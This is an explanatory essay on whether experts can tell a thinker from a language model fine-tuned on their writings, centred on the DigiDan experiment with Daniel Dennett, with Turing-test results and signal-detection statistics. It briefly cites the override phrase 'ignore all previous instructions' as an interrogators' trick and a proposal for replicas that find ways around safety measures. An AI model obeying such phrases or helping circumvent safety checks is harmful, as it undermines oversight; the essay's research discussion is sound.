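# Can experts tell a thinker from a language model trained on the thinker's writings, and what does it show if they cannot?

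## What these tests are and how a model is trained to imitate one person

An expert indistinguishability test is a blind test in which people who know a thinker's work try to tell that thinker's text from a language model's imitation of it. Typically, a philosopher writes a paragraph answering a question, such as what a self is, and a model trained on the philosopher's books writes one or more answers to the same question. A specialist who has read perhaps a thousand pages of the philosopher then sees all the answers in random order, without names, and has to pick the real one. In the best-known result, from *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023), experts on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett picked his answer out of five about half the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

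In such a test, the target person is the thinker being imitated, the imitation model is the program, and the corpus is the set of the person's texts used to train it. What a specialist's mistake shows depends partly on how the imitation model produced its paragraph.

### From predicting text to imitating a person

A language model is a program that calculates, for a given text, the probability of every token that might come next. A token is a short run of characters, on average about three quarters of an English word. To produce an answer, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text until it reaches a stopping point. Because the draw is usually partly random, the same question can produce a different answer on each run, so an experimenter can collect four imitations of one reply.

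The probabilities come from training. At each position t in a training text with tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the model gives some probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions. The lower the probability the model gave a token, the more that token adds to the sum.

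Doing this well takes more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked solution of 347 × 28 requires a method for multiplying, and continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of Barack Obama. They use "personas" to mean the characters, real or invented, that a language model learns to simulate during this general training. A much-discussed author may well be one of these personas before anyone tries to build an imitation.

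To fine-tune a general model, the experimenter continues its training on one person's books, articles and interviews alone, lowering the same sum over those texts. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe the result as a compromise between the model's default weightings and the structure of the new corpus. GPT-3, the OpenAI model they used, had learned from hundreds of billions of words, while even a prolific philosopher leaves only a few million. The model's English and general knowledge therefore come overwhelmingly from other people's writing, and fine-tuning then shifts its probabilities toward one author's vocabulary, stock examples and favourite conclusions.

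The sum doesn't separate those things. A word the author always uses and a view the author always defends both count only as far as they help predict the next token. The sum doesn't include views the author would take on matters the corpus never touches, so the model can get those right only by generalising from what the corpus does cover.

Prompting leaves the weights alone. The experimenter puts a description of the person, or samples of their writing, in front of the question, and the unchanged model continues from there. Such prompts can be very long. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, mention one system that puts two hours of interview transcripts before the question and another that includes a person's raw answers to a 500-question survey. *Sideloading*, an online essay, describes book-length prompts about a person, which the builder improves round by round from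 that person's feedback. Take the prompt away and the model is what it was before. (A fine-tuned model needs a prompt as well, but a line or two will do.)

Retrieval adds a search step. The corpus is stored in a database, and when a question arrives, a search program finds the passages that look most relevant and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Wellyanto and colleagues built such a system for one member of their team, using ten years of that person's personal messages. Retrieval can give the model the person's actual words on a question if they wrote about it, but otherwise it can only return the most closely related passages.

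The best method of imitation depends on what is being measured. *IMPersona* (2025), in which models chatted for three minutes with someone who knew the person being imitated, favoured fine-tuning over prompting and combined it with a memory system covering up to eleven years of messages. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, 2026) used one volunteer's ten-year message archive. Fine-tuning did better on everyday chat, where the person's style shows, while retrieval and memory systems did better on questions about opinions and preferences. One volunteer is weak evidence, but the Dennett model relied on fine-tuning, which in Guo's data was better at reproducing style than opinions when compared with the other methods.

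The essayist Gwern, however, argues in *Guardian Angels* (2026) that no amount of sample text in a prompt will make a current chatbot write like Gwern, because a prompt mostly helps a model locate a pattern it has already learned. Gwern has an interest in this conclusion, having founded a startup to build models that keep training on their user's corrections. The argument fits the finding in *IMPersona* that fine-tuning beats prompting, and it doesn't conflict with Guo's split, since Gwern's complaint is largely about prose.

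### Three questions about an imitation

A reader can ask whether an imitation seems human, whether it seems to be by the person imitated, or whether it is what that person would say. These questions are easy to confuse because the answer to all three is no when the imitation is bad enough.

The ordinary Turing test checks whether a text seems human. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with students and paid online participants. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a hidden person and a hidden program simultaneously for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. When the prompt gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a character to play, interrogators judged it to be the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without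 the character. Guessing at random would give 50%, so interrogators picked the model in character more often than the real people.

The character was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* quotes the prompt's instructions to spell carelessly, type mostly in lowercase and rarely punctuate. This style suited the way interrogators judged, since they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and most often gave linguistic style as the reason for their verdict.

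Newer models have also done well under harder conditions. In a replication with fifteen-minute conversations, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators chose GPT-5, again playing a character, as the human 59% of the time. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected judges to do better because Finnish is scarcer in training data. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right.

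The slangy introvert GPT-4.5 played doesn't exist, so nobody could check whether the model had given that person's real opinions. Brunet (2026) notes more generally in *Identity from the Outside* that an invented persona can pass a test of human-likeness, and that a system can be strongly human-like without resembling any particular person.

A judge has to know a person to decide whether a text seems to be theirs. Wellyanto and colleagues built a test on this, the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator who knows the target chats with both the target and an impersonator, aware that the impersonator is trying to pass as the target. The conversation keeps to a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that the interrogator can't identify the target by asking about last year's birthday present. In rounds with only human players, interrogators said they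 relied on writing style, personality and biographical facts. An expert test on a philosopher replaces friends with readers and biography with published views, but the judge still has to recognize the person by comparing each text with the picture of them that the judge already has.

A judge's impression can't settle whether the text is what this person would say, because that depends on the person. A good student's flat summary may report a philosopher's view exactly without sounding like the philosopher, and a paragraph with all the philosopher's mannerisms may get the view wrong. Brunet's criterion of "fidelity to a target person" covers both the sound and the view, which is reasonable for a general framework but too coarse here.

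Studies of ordinary people suggest how far a model's answers can differ from those of the person it imitates. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 preregistered studies by Peng and others of "digital twins", models of individuals each built from more than 500 survey answers. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' responses correlated with the same person's own responses at only 0.20, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation in the people's responses. The twins did only modestly better than a model with no information about the individual. Asking judges whether the twins sounded right would not have revealed the low correlation. However, these twins imitated survey respondents and worked from prompts, so the result is weak evidence about a model fine-tuned on fifteen books of philosophy.

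### Why a living target matters

Peng's comparison was possible because the people were available to answer. Before turning to Dennett, Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained a pilot model on Kant in English translation. A Kant scholar can say whether its paragraphs read like Kant. But if two scholars disagree about what Kant would have said about robots and belief, they can appeal only to the texts the model was trained on.

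A living philosopher can answer a new question before the model does, as Dennett did, which provides a true answer, at least as of that day, to compare with the model's. The philosopher can also read the model's answer and say whether they would endorse it, or refuse permission for the model altogether. Strasser (2023), in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*, reports that the experimenters asked Dennett's permission before training and gave him the final say over who may use the model and which outputs they publish. Dennett died in April 2024, so anyone who wants to know what he would have said about something new can no longer ask him, just as a Kant scholar can't ask Kant.

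### What hangs on it in practice

The difference matters most to people who want an imitation to work in the person's place. Several such proposals come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *Project MIRI as a Service* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley) suggests fine-tuning the best available model on everything an alignment researcher has written, then asking the replica to criticise research plans and find ways around safety measures. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) goes further and considers having a model predict research that humans have not yet done, such as the posts on a specialist forum in 2050.

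The difficulty, as the researcher johnswentworth points out in *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, is that a model asked for future work must produce ideas nobody has had yet, so it must go well beyond the writing it learned from. A replica that reproduced only a researcher's voice would attach a trusted name to conclusions the researcher might reject. A commenter on *Project MIRI as a Service* proposed checking a replica by asking it and the researcher the same questions, seeing how far their answers differ, and letting the researcher rate it as a substitute.

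## The experiment with Daniel Dennett

Schwitzgebel and colleagues tested whether experts could tell Dennett from a language model trained on his writings, to find out how close a machine could come to expert philosophy. Since the quality of philosophy is hard to measure, they judged it indirectly, reasoning that if specialists struggle to tell a model's paragraphs from those of one of the world's best-known philosophers, the model's paragraphs are probably not bad. They used GPT-3 in 2022, and newer models have long since surpassed it, so the scores reveal little about what a current model could do.

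The study was new because it tested specialists. The only rigorous earlier test of recent models that the team knew of, by Clark and colleagues in 2021, asked ordinary participants whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or by GPT-3. They were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But recipes and short news items are formulaic, and the participants had no special knowledge. Someone who has read Dennett for years ought to be better at telling his writing from a model's.

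### Building and questioning DigiDan

Dennett gave the team all of his philosophical work that existed in digital form. They converted most of it, 15 books and 269 articles, to plain text and removed headers, footnotes and scanning errors. They then cut the text, about three million tokens in all, into 1,828 segments of at most 2,000 tokens. Published interviews supplied 254 of the segments, which was useful because the model would be answering interview questions. On 11 March 2022 the team fine-tuned Davinci, the most powerful version of GPT-3 then available, for four epochs, or passes through the corpus. They called the result DigiDan.

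Some later systems, such as Google's LaMDA, generated several candidate replies, filtered and ranked them, and consulted outside sources. GPT-3 did none of this, so whatever DigiDan got right came from next-token prediction alone.

The prompt had two lines. The first contained the word "Interviewer" and the question, and the second contained only Dennett's name and a colon, for the model to continue. The team had tried longer, more detailed prompts but preferred the short one because a fuller description might have nudged the answers toward particular views, and because the short prompt led the model to speak as Dennett instead of about him.

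The researchers wrote ten questions on themes from across Dennett's work, including consciousness, free will, God, animal suffering and the merits of the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor. Most had more than one part. One, for example, asked what a self is and how people come to think of themselves as having one. Dennett had published a great deal on these subjects, so the model's corpus already covered most of the questions.

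Dennett's answers ran from 40 to 122 words. The team then collected four answers to each question from DigiDan, using OpenAI's default settings because no others they tried did notably better.

### What "no cherry-picking" meant

People who showed impressive samples of GPT-3's writing had often picked the best of many attempts. Schwitzgebel and colleagues wanted to test the model's answers without this selection. They discarded any answer more than five words shorter than Dennett's and cut the others at the first full stop after that minimum length, which was 55 words if Dennett's answer was 60. If the model began to write the interviewer's next question, they treated the answer as finished.

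The researchers kept the first four answers that passed, good or bad. They made all quotation marks and dashes uniform so that typography wouldn't reveal the source of an answer, but they didn't change the wording.

For eight of the ten questions, the team discarded at most two outputs each. The other two questions, which had drawn some of Dennett's longer answers, took 16 and 22 attempts to get four usable texts each. Eric Schwitzgebel's first account of the study, *Results* (2022), on his blog The Splintered Mind, put the discards at about a third of all outputs. The counts in the later paper imply more, at least 30 out of 70. The team discarded nearly all of them for their length, which has no obvious connection with how much a text resembles Dennett. It rejected two others, one because it described Dennett's view in the third person and one because it was potentially offensive. Rejecting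 the potentially offensive one was a judgment rather than the application of a mechanical rule, but a single answer can't have changed the results much.

The Splintered Mind also reports three mistakes in cutting the texts to length. One affected the question that experts found hardest, and the other two affected questions they found easy. Leaving out all three questions would lower the experts' average from 51% to about 48%, so the mistakes don't explain the result.

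A reader of the blog suggested that if an expert had picked the best quarter of the model's outputs, the specialists might have done barely better than chance. Schwitzgebel replied that their score would probably have fallen further, but he doubted it would have reached chance. Somebody using such a model to write in a philosopher's name would naturally generate a dozen paragraphs and keep the best. The published figure describes the model on its own, so it probably understates what that person could pass off as the philosopher's work.

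### How the three groups did

Dennett or Strasser nominated and contacted the 25 experts, of whom 68% had read more than a thousand pages of Dennett's work. A second group of 302 people followed links from Schwitzgebel's blog, Twitter and Facebook. The third group was 98 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They all had at least a bachelor's degree, and received $3 each, plus a dollar if they got at least three questions right.

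Experts and blog readers answered all ten questions. They knew that Dennett had written one of the five answers to each question and that a program trained on his works had generated the other four. They were told not to look anything up. After picking an answer, they rated all five on a scale from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like what Dennett might say").

The online participants did a different task. The team assumed that few of them would know Dennett, so it referred to him only as "a well-known philosopher" and asked them which answer came from the actual human. Each person got five questions drawn at random from the ten and rated how much each answer resembled what a real human philosopher might say.

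| Group | People | Share of picks that were right | Average rating of Dennett's answers | Average rating of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett experts | 25 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Blog readers | 302 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Online participants | 98 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

The team had predicted that experts would average at least 80% correct. The experts fell far short of that, although they clearly beat the 20% expected from guessing. No expert got all ten questions right, and only one got nine. Most scored between three and eight.

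The blog readers scored about the same as the experts, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. The blog readers were unusually well informed, with 57% holding advanced degrees in philosophy and 64% having read more than a hundred pages of Dennett.

The online participants, 83% of whom had never heard of Dennett, averaged 1.2 right out of five, which was not significantly better than guessing. They rated Dennett's answers and the model's almost identically. Strasser reports that the first version of GPTzero, a program for detecting machine-written text, classed all 40 of the model's answers as human-like.

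On average, experts rated Dennett's answers between "somewhat" and "a lot" like what he might say, and the model's answers much closer to "a little". They distinguished Dennett from the model more clearly in their ratings than in their picks, because one convincing imitation among the four was enough to make an expert pick wrongly.

Dennett's own answers also fell well short of a 5, perhaps partly because of how he wrote them. P.D. Magnus, a commenter on The Splintered Mind, wondered whether Dennett would have answered differently in an ordinary interview, without knowing that his answers would appear alongside a machine's. Another commenter found the answers much more quippy than anything in his books. Schwitzgebel acknowledged that knowing the purpose might have influenced Dennett, and that short written replies may come out denser than spoken ones or passages in a longer work. Specialists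 who knew Dennett from his books were therefore expecting a style that he wasn't quite using.

### Easy questions and bad answers

The experts' success rate ranged from 20% to 80% across the questions. They did best on the questions about Chalmers (80%) and Fodor (76%), where Dennett's answers were recognizable because he called the two men "Dave" and "Jerry". DigiDan used their surnames, except in one answer that referred to Chalmers only by pronouns. A blog reader who noticed the pattern during the quiz attributed it to the training data, since a philosopher writing a book uses surnames even for friends.

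A judge who recognises Dennett from a first name has not weighed any philosophy. Without those two questions, the experts' average drops to 44%. Excluding them is probably a little unfair to the experts, because some would have picked correctly anyway. Not everyone noticed the clue, as blog readers scored 84% on the Chalmers question but only 52% on the Fodor question.

Experts also did well on the questions about the self (72% correct) and animal suffering (64%), and in later conversations respondents suggested that they had relied on style and content for those questions. On the other six questions, experts were right 36% of the time. On two of those six, whether robots could have beliefs and whether people have free will, more experts picked one particular model answer than picked Dennett's.

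Nine of DigiDan's 40 answers fooled none of the experts, who gave them an average rating of 1.68. The two worst scored 1.20 each, and one of these described consciousness as one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe. Dennett spent much of his career arguing against that kind of awe, and in an interview for Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023) he compared consciousness to card tricks.

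The other answer was about animals. It included the claims that suffering in chimpanzees is very unlikely and that treating animals humanely is like treating a stone well. A later claim, that nobody can treat a dog badly, was contradicted in the next sentence.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues agree with the experts that neither answer is at all like what Dennett would say. But the online participants rated the one about consciousness 3.59, higher than their average for Dennett's own answers. The team thinks a philosopher with other opinions might well have written it, so a reader had to know Dennett's position to see what was wrong.

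Three years later, in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Schwitzgebel (2025) judged that the model had captured Dennett's content better than his style, because it lacked his wit and sparkle. This seems to conflict with Guo's finding that fine-tuning reproduces style better than opinions. But Schwitzgebel was only giving his impression of a model he had helped to build, and its two worst answers failed on content.

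### Was the model reciting?

When the team presented their first results, some listeners objected that DigiDan might be repeating Dennett's own sentences. Fine-tuning can overtrain a model, so that it reproduces long stretches of its training text. The experts would then have mistaken something Dennett had written earlier for what he wrote for the experiment, as Schwitzgebel (2022) explains the objection in *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words*.

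The team first ran the answers through Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that universities use on student essays, after adding Dennett's works to the texts it searched. Turnitin found 5% overall similarity and marked no passage as similar to the training corpus. Overall similarity below 10 to 15% is ordinary for honest work. But Turnitin's method is proprietary, so outsiders can't see exactly what it counts as a match.

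The researchers also did a simple text search. They put all the text in lower case, removed the punctuation and looked for every sequence of six or more words that appeared in both the model's answers and the corpus. If an answer contained "the mind is a kind of machine" and a book contained "the mind is a kind of theatre", that would count as one six-word match. They compared 3,240 words of the model's answers with about two million words of Dennett's writing.

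The search found 21 matching strings. The longest, at eleven words, was "in my new book" followed by the title *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. Most of the rest were stock phrases of analytic philosophy, such as "of course it begs the question". The closest to a distinctive habit was "there is no such thing as", which appears in 24 of the training texts and fits Dennett's readiness to deny the existence of things that others accept.

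Any author repeats himself to some extent, so the team ran the same search on Dennett's own ten answers. Apart from the title of a famous paper about frogs' eyes, they found two matches of six words or more, one of them a well-known quotation from Hobbes. The model's text contained 124 different five-word strings that also occur in the corpus, or 3.8 per hundred words, while Dennett's answers contained 18, or 2.4 per hundred. DigiDan reused Dennett's phrases more often than Dennett did, and the team suggest that it may in some respects have been a "supernormal" Dennett. A slight excess of his favourite phrases might have helped it with judges who were looking for them, though nobody tested that.

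These checks make recitation a poor explanation of the experts' mistakes, but other models might not pass them. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared recent systems using the Jaccard score, which divides what two texts have in common by everything that appears in either, so that 0 means no overlap and 1 means complete overlap. Human authors' closest matches with their own other work averaged 0.33, while Gemini 3 Pro's imitations averaged above 0.9. Telling Gemini not to copy hardly helped, though the same instruction cut GPT 5.2 Pro's exact sentence matches from 13 to 1 and Grok 4.1's from 38 to 2. A judge who attributed one of Gemini's texts to the author might have been recognising the author's own words.

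Both Dennett checks looked mainly at wording. Turnitin tries to catch paraphrase, but a model that restated an argument from one of Dennett's books in new sentences would have a good chance of passing. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say that borrowing ideas this way might be undetectable as plagiarism. So although DigiDan's sentences were new, they could still express views that Dennett had published decades earlier.

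### What the experimenters did not claim

The model's answers ran from 37 to 146 words, too short for a long argument. The team had seen a smaller model, trained on Schwitzgebel's blog, produce several hundred words that at first glance resembled extended philosophical reasoning. They left it to later research to test whether specialists would find longer texts equally hard to tell apart. They also left open whether the result would hold for other philosophers, though they doubted that Dennett's prose is especially easy to imitate.

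The judges could not ask questions. Both the paper and the blog post say that this was not a Turing test, which needs a substantial exchange and preferably an interrogator who knows how chatbots fail. Schwitzgebel and colleagues assumed that Dennett experts would have recognized DigiDan as a machine in conversation. DigiDan could use only the last 2,048 tokens of a conversation, about 1,500 words, so it would have lost track of anything earlier.

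Nobody tested this assumption by running the conversation. It looks less safe for newer models, given how GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 did in Jones and Bergen's tests, but the interrogators in those tests weren't trying to recognise an author whose books they had read.

The paper warns most firmly against using such a model as a source. DigiDan did not reliably give Dennett's views, and some of its answers sounded like him but were far from anything he would endorse. The team worried that students might question a model of an author instead of reading the author, and they advised caution about releasing one to the public even with the author's permission. Strasser told Vice (*In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*) that some outputs will always be false and that users don't know which ones. Someone who consults a replica usually doesn't have the author's real answer to compare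 with the model's, as the experts in the experiment did.

### Dennett's reaction and the end of DigiDan

Dennett told Vice that most of the machine's answers were "pretty good", while a few were nonsense or obvious failures to understand his views. He said a few of the best contained something he would sign on to "without further ado". He didn't say exactly how many answers he meant or which ones, so nobody can compare his approvals with the experts' choices.

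Dennett called GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist" and wanted legislation against some uses of such systems. But he could imagine harmless uses, and suggested to the team that an artist or composer might generate many outputs, choose the most promising, edit them lightly and reasonably present them as original work. He also discussed using DigiDan to find quotations from his own writings.

The paper credits a 2022 interview with Dennett in The Economist for the idea that presenting machine text as the position of a living person amounts to counterfeiting that person. In May 2023 he made the case at length in The Atlantic. In the long extracts printed in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he calls counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wanted governments to outlaw making them and passing them along. To enforce this, he proposed a watermark like the one on banknotes,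 severe penalties for anyone who disabled it, and liability for the companies whose products others misused.

Philosophical Disquisitions, a blog that examined Dennett's argument, points out that he objected to fake people in general, and that simulations of real individuals are only one kind. His main fear was the loss of trust. He told Tufts Now in October 2023 that he had been devoting almost all his energy to the subject for months, and that people would end up not knowing whom to believe.

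Some philosophers found this hard to reconcile with his earlier work. Dennett had long held that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well, an approach he called the intentional stance. One commenter on Daily Nous asked what he could say to someone who found it useful to treat counterfeit people as real. Others replied that he had never equated having beliefs with being a person, and that whether a machine has beliefs is a separate question from whether the law should let it pose as human. The reply seems right, because Dennett objected to the deception, which the law can ban without a theory of belief, just as it can ban forged banknotes without a theory of money.

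The United States did not adopt a general ban. Three years later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was still asking for one in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*. Dennett had sent Marcus the manuscript of his own essay the night before Marcus testified to the US Senate.

According to *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser 2025), Dennett had agreed with the team in advance that third parties would not get access to his replica, DigiDan, and that it would not be kept after his death. He appeared with it once more, in an interview with Strasser at a conference in Berlin, shortly before he died in 2024. The team then deleted the model, as promised.

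The ten questions, Dennett's answers and the 40 machine answers are still available in the paper's online supplement. New judges could use them to try to do better than the experts did, but they could not ask DigiDan new questions.

### Has anyone repeated it?

No one appears to have published a repeat of the full experiment with a current model, a living philosopher and a panel of specialists. When *From Text to Discovery* (2026) reviewed what language models can do in philosophy, it still relied on the GPT-3 study and took the result to show that models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning, particularly for non-specialist readers. That conclusion goes too far, because the experimenters themselves considered the paragraphs too short for a lengthy argument.

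The closest successor in philosophy is e-Schwitz, a replica of Eric Schwitzgebel that his student Bhavya Sharma built. Schwitzgebel describes it in his 2025 post but reports no blind test with people who know his work.

In 2026 the political essayist Richard Hanania ran a similar test on himself in *Can AI Replace Me Already?*. He wrote two articles, had Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT each write a version of both, and asked people on X and Substack to pick his from the three versions of each. Both models are far stronger than GPT-3, but he only prompted them, without fine-tuning, and his judges were whoever chose to answer. He also told the models which arguments to make. In one prompt, about a Senate primary in Maine, he specified the comparison with Donald Trump's rise and the conclusion that populism wins because voters want it. Readers who mistook such an article for Hanania's would have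 been fooled by the writing, since he had supplied most of the opinions.

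## What "indistinguishable" means and how it is measured

Schwitzgebel and colleagues conclude that DigiDan's answers were "not reliably distinguishable" from Dennett's, although their experts identified Dennett's answer two and a half times as often as they would have by guessing. The two are compatible, because an expert who is wrong on half the questions isn't reliable. But the team then treat "indistinguishability by experts" as a measure of the answers' quality, and without the word "reliably" the claim no longer fits their figures.

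### Indistinguishable to whom, and under what conditions

Whether two sources of text are indistinguishable depends on the judges, the questions, the length of the texts and the kind of contact the judges have with the sources. A model that passes may fail if a researcher changes any of these.

The choice of judges made a large difference in Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an earlier paper on the experiment in which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. A second model, LLaMa-3.1, played the same slangy introvert, and interrogators chose it over the real person in 56% of games. That average combines 45% among psychology students with 65% among paid online participants. Without the character, both models did significantly worse than real people when students were judging, but not when the online participants were. (The prompts for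 the two groups differed slightly, so the judges may not be the whole explanation.)

The choice of questions mattered just as much in the Dennett study. Of the experts, 80% got the question about Chalmers right, but only 20% got the one about robots right. Ten questions like the first would have made DigiDan look easy to spot, while ten like the second would have made it look like a perfect imitation.

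Longer passages make human and machine text easier to tell apart because small differences add up. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) gives figures for a detector that scores a passage by the average log-probability a language model assigns to its tokens. The average scores for human and machine text differed by about a tenth of a standard deviation on 10-token passages and by about one standard deviation on 200-token passages. The length a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the difference per token, so if a better imitation halves the difference, the detector needs four times as much text. A specialist reading Dennett doesn't work like this detector, but also has less evidence in 40 words than in 400.

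A judge who can talk to the source can test it. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were most often right when they said something strange to see the reaction, or tried a standard trick such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions. The Dennett experts could do neither, but they could compare the real answer with the imitations, an advantage that someone who comes across a single paragraph online doesn't have.

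How long judges have to talk may also affect the result. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for the human. Participants needed more than five minutes, and Temtsin suggests that shorter limits may explain why models passed other tests. Time limits can't fully explain those passes, since GPT-5 later did well in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute conversations, but Temtsin tested the older GPT-4.

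### At chance, often wrong, or preferring the model

Researchers and journalists use "indistinguishable" when judges do no better than guessing, when they beat guessing but are often wrong, or when they pick the model's text more often than the person's. In the Finnish Turing test, judges did no better than guessing. Segersven and Henttonen also recorded 178 provisional verdicts during the games, of which 66 were right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. The Dennett experts beat guessing but were often wrong.

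Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its games, well above the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart. Reversing every verdict would have correctly identified the machine in 73% of those games. The conversations therefore held plenty of evidence about which party was the machine, but the interrogators misinterpreted it.

Preference can also be a poor measure of whether judges can tell who wrote a text. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained creative writers and three language models imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. The writers then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a human and one by a model, without being told which was which. They preferred the human's excerpt in 82.7% of cases when the models worked from prompts, but the model's in 62% after fine-tuning on an author's complete works.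 Chakrabarty and Dhillon introduce the study as being about AI that becomes "indistinguishable from or even preferred over" expert writers. But neither excerpt was by the imitated author, and the judges were rating quality and closeness to that author's style, so a judge could have recognized the model's excerpt and still preferred it.

Experts can score at the chance rate and still prefer some answers to others. On the robot question, 5 of the 25 experts picked Dennett's answer, which is the 20% expected from guessing. But 11 picked one of DigiDan's answers, 8 picked another, 1 picked a third and nobody picked the fourth. If all 25 had been guessing, a split this uneven would come up about twice in a thousand tries. The experts had a definite idea of what Dennett would say about robots, and it led most of them to pick one of the model's answers.

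Averaging over judges can mislead in the same way. If half a panel always picked the person and half always picked the model, the panel would score 50% in a two-way choice even though every judge could tell the texts apart perfectly. The same thing happened to a lesser degree with LLaMa-3.1's 56%.

### What 51% out of five amounts to

The experts picked Dennett's answer about half the time, which would match chance only if they had been choosing between two answers. Comparing this result with a two-way test such as Turing's requires an estimate of how often the same experts would have been right if each of Dennett's answers had been paired with a single answer from DigiDan. Nobody ran that test, so the estimate requires a model of how people choose.

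Psychologists usually measure a judge's sensitivity using signal detection theory, which they developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. The theory treats the judge's impression of how Dennett-like each answer is as a number, and assumes the judge picks the answer with the highest number. The numbers for the machine's answers vary randomly, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Those for Dennett's answers follow the same distribution shifted upward by d′, which is the judge's sensitivity. A judge with a d′ of 0 is guessing.

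With M answers on the page, the probability of picking the real one is

P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(M−1) dx,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(x) is the share of that curve lying below x. For each value x that Dennett's answer might score, the formula takes the probability density of that score and multiplies it by the probability that all M − 1 machine answers score lower. It then adds up the results over every x.

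The integral has no simple solution, so Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, worked out the values by computer. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, repeated the calculation with different software and got nearly identical values. For 51% correct with five options, the table gives a d′ of 1.05.

Given one answer from Dennett and one from the machine, the judge is right if Dennett's scores higher. The two scores are independent normal variables, so their difference is also normal, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2. With d′ = 1.05, the probability of being right is Φ(1.05/√2), or Φ(0.74), which is about 77%.

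The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a different rule in 1959. Each option has a weight, and people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. If each of the four machine answers has weight 1 and Dennett's has weight w, then w/(w + 4) = 0.51, so w is about 4.16. With only one machine answer to compare, the probability of choosing Dennett's would be w/(w + 1), or about 81%.

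| | Right among five | d′ | Right in a pair, signal detection | Right in a pair, Luce's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Online participants | 24% | 0.16 | 55% | 56% |
| Blog readers | 48% | 0.96 | 75% | 79% |
| Dennett experts | 51% | 1.05 | 77% | 81% |
| Experts, as the team predicted | 80% | 2.05 | 93% | 94% |

The two rules are closely related. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, shows that Luce's rule also describes a judge who picks the strongest of several random impressions, if those impressions follow a lopsided curve called the double exponential instead of the normal curve. The 77% and 81% figures differ only because the rules assume different curves, and the Dennett data provide very little evidence about the curve's actual shape.

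The other assumptions are more doubtful. Both calculations assume that the impressions are independent and equally variable for Dennett and for the machine, that the four machine answers are interchangeable, and that one sensitivity fits all judges and questions well enough. Judges picked the four machine answers to the robot question 11, 8, 1 and 0 times, so those answers were not interchangeable. Sensitivity also clearly varied by question. The experts scored 44% without the two questions that Dennett's use of first names gave away, which converts to about 72% in a pair, and 36% on the six hardest questions, which converts to about 66%.

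The experts' average is also subject to sampling error, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.19 to 5.97 right out of ten. Under the signal detection model, that corresponds to picking Dennett's answer from a pair roughly 71% to 83% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance. The Dennett experts could therefore tell him from the language model, though imperfectly. Jones and Bergen's interrogators separated GPT-4.5 from real people about as consistently, but they usually mistook the model for the person.

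### Why "no different from chance" does not mean equal

The online participants' results seem to support "indistinguishable" best. They averaged 1.20 right out of five, which was not significantly different from the 1 expected from guessing (p = .09). If they had all been guessing, an average at least that far from 1, in either direction, would turn up about 9% of the time. By convention, researchers call a difference significant only if that figure is below 5%.

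There may still be a difference, even though the result missed that threshold. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.97 to 1.44 correct answers, or 19% to 29%, which is consistent with guessing but also with finding the real philosopher almost one and a half times as often as guessers do. The team used two-sided tests throughout, which allow for scores below chance as well as above it. If they had predicted in advance that the participants would beat guessing and tested only for that, p would have been about .045, and the same answers would have counted as significant.

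The participants weren't guessing on the question about robots. Of the 47 who saw it, 18 (38%) picked Dennett's answer. That would be very unlikely by luck (p = .002), even for the most extreme result among ten questions. Of the experts, 20% picked his answer.

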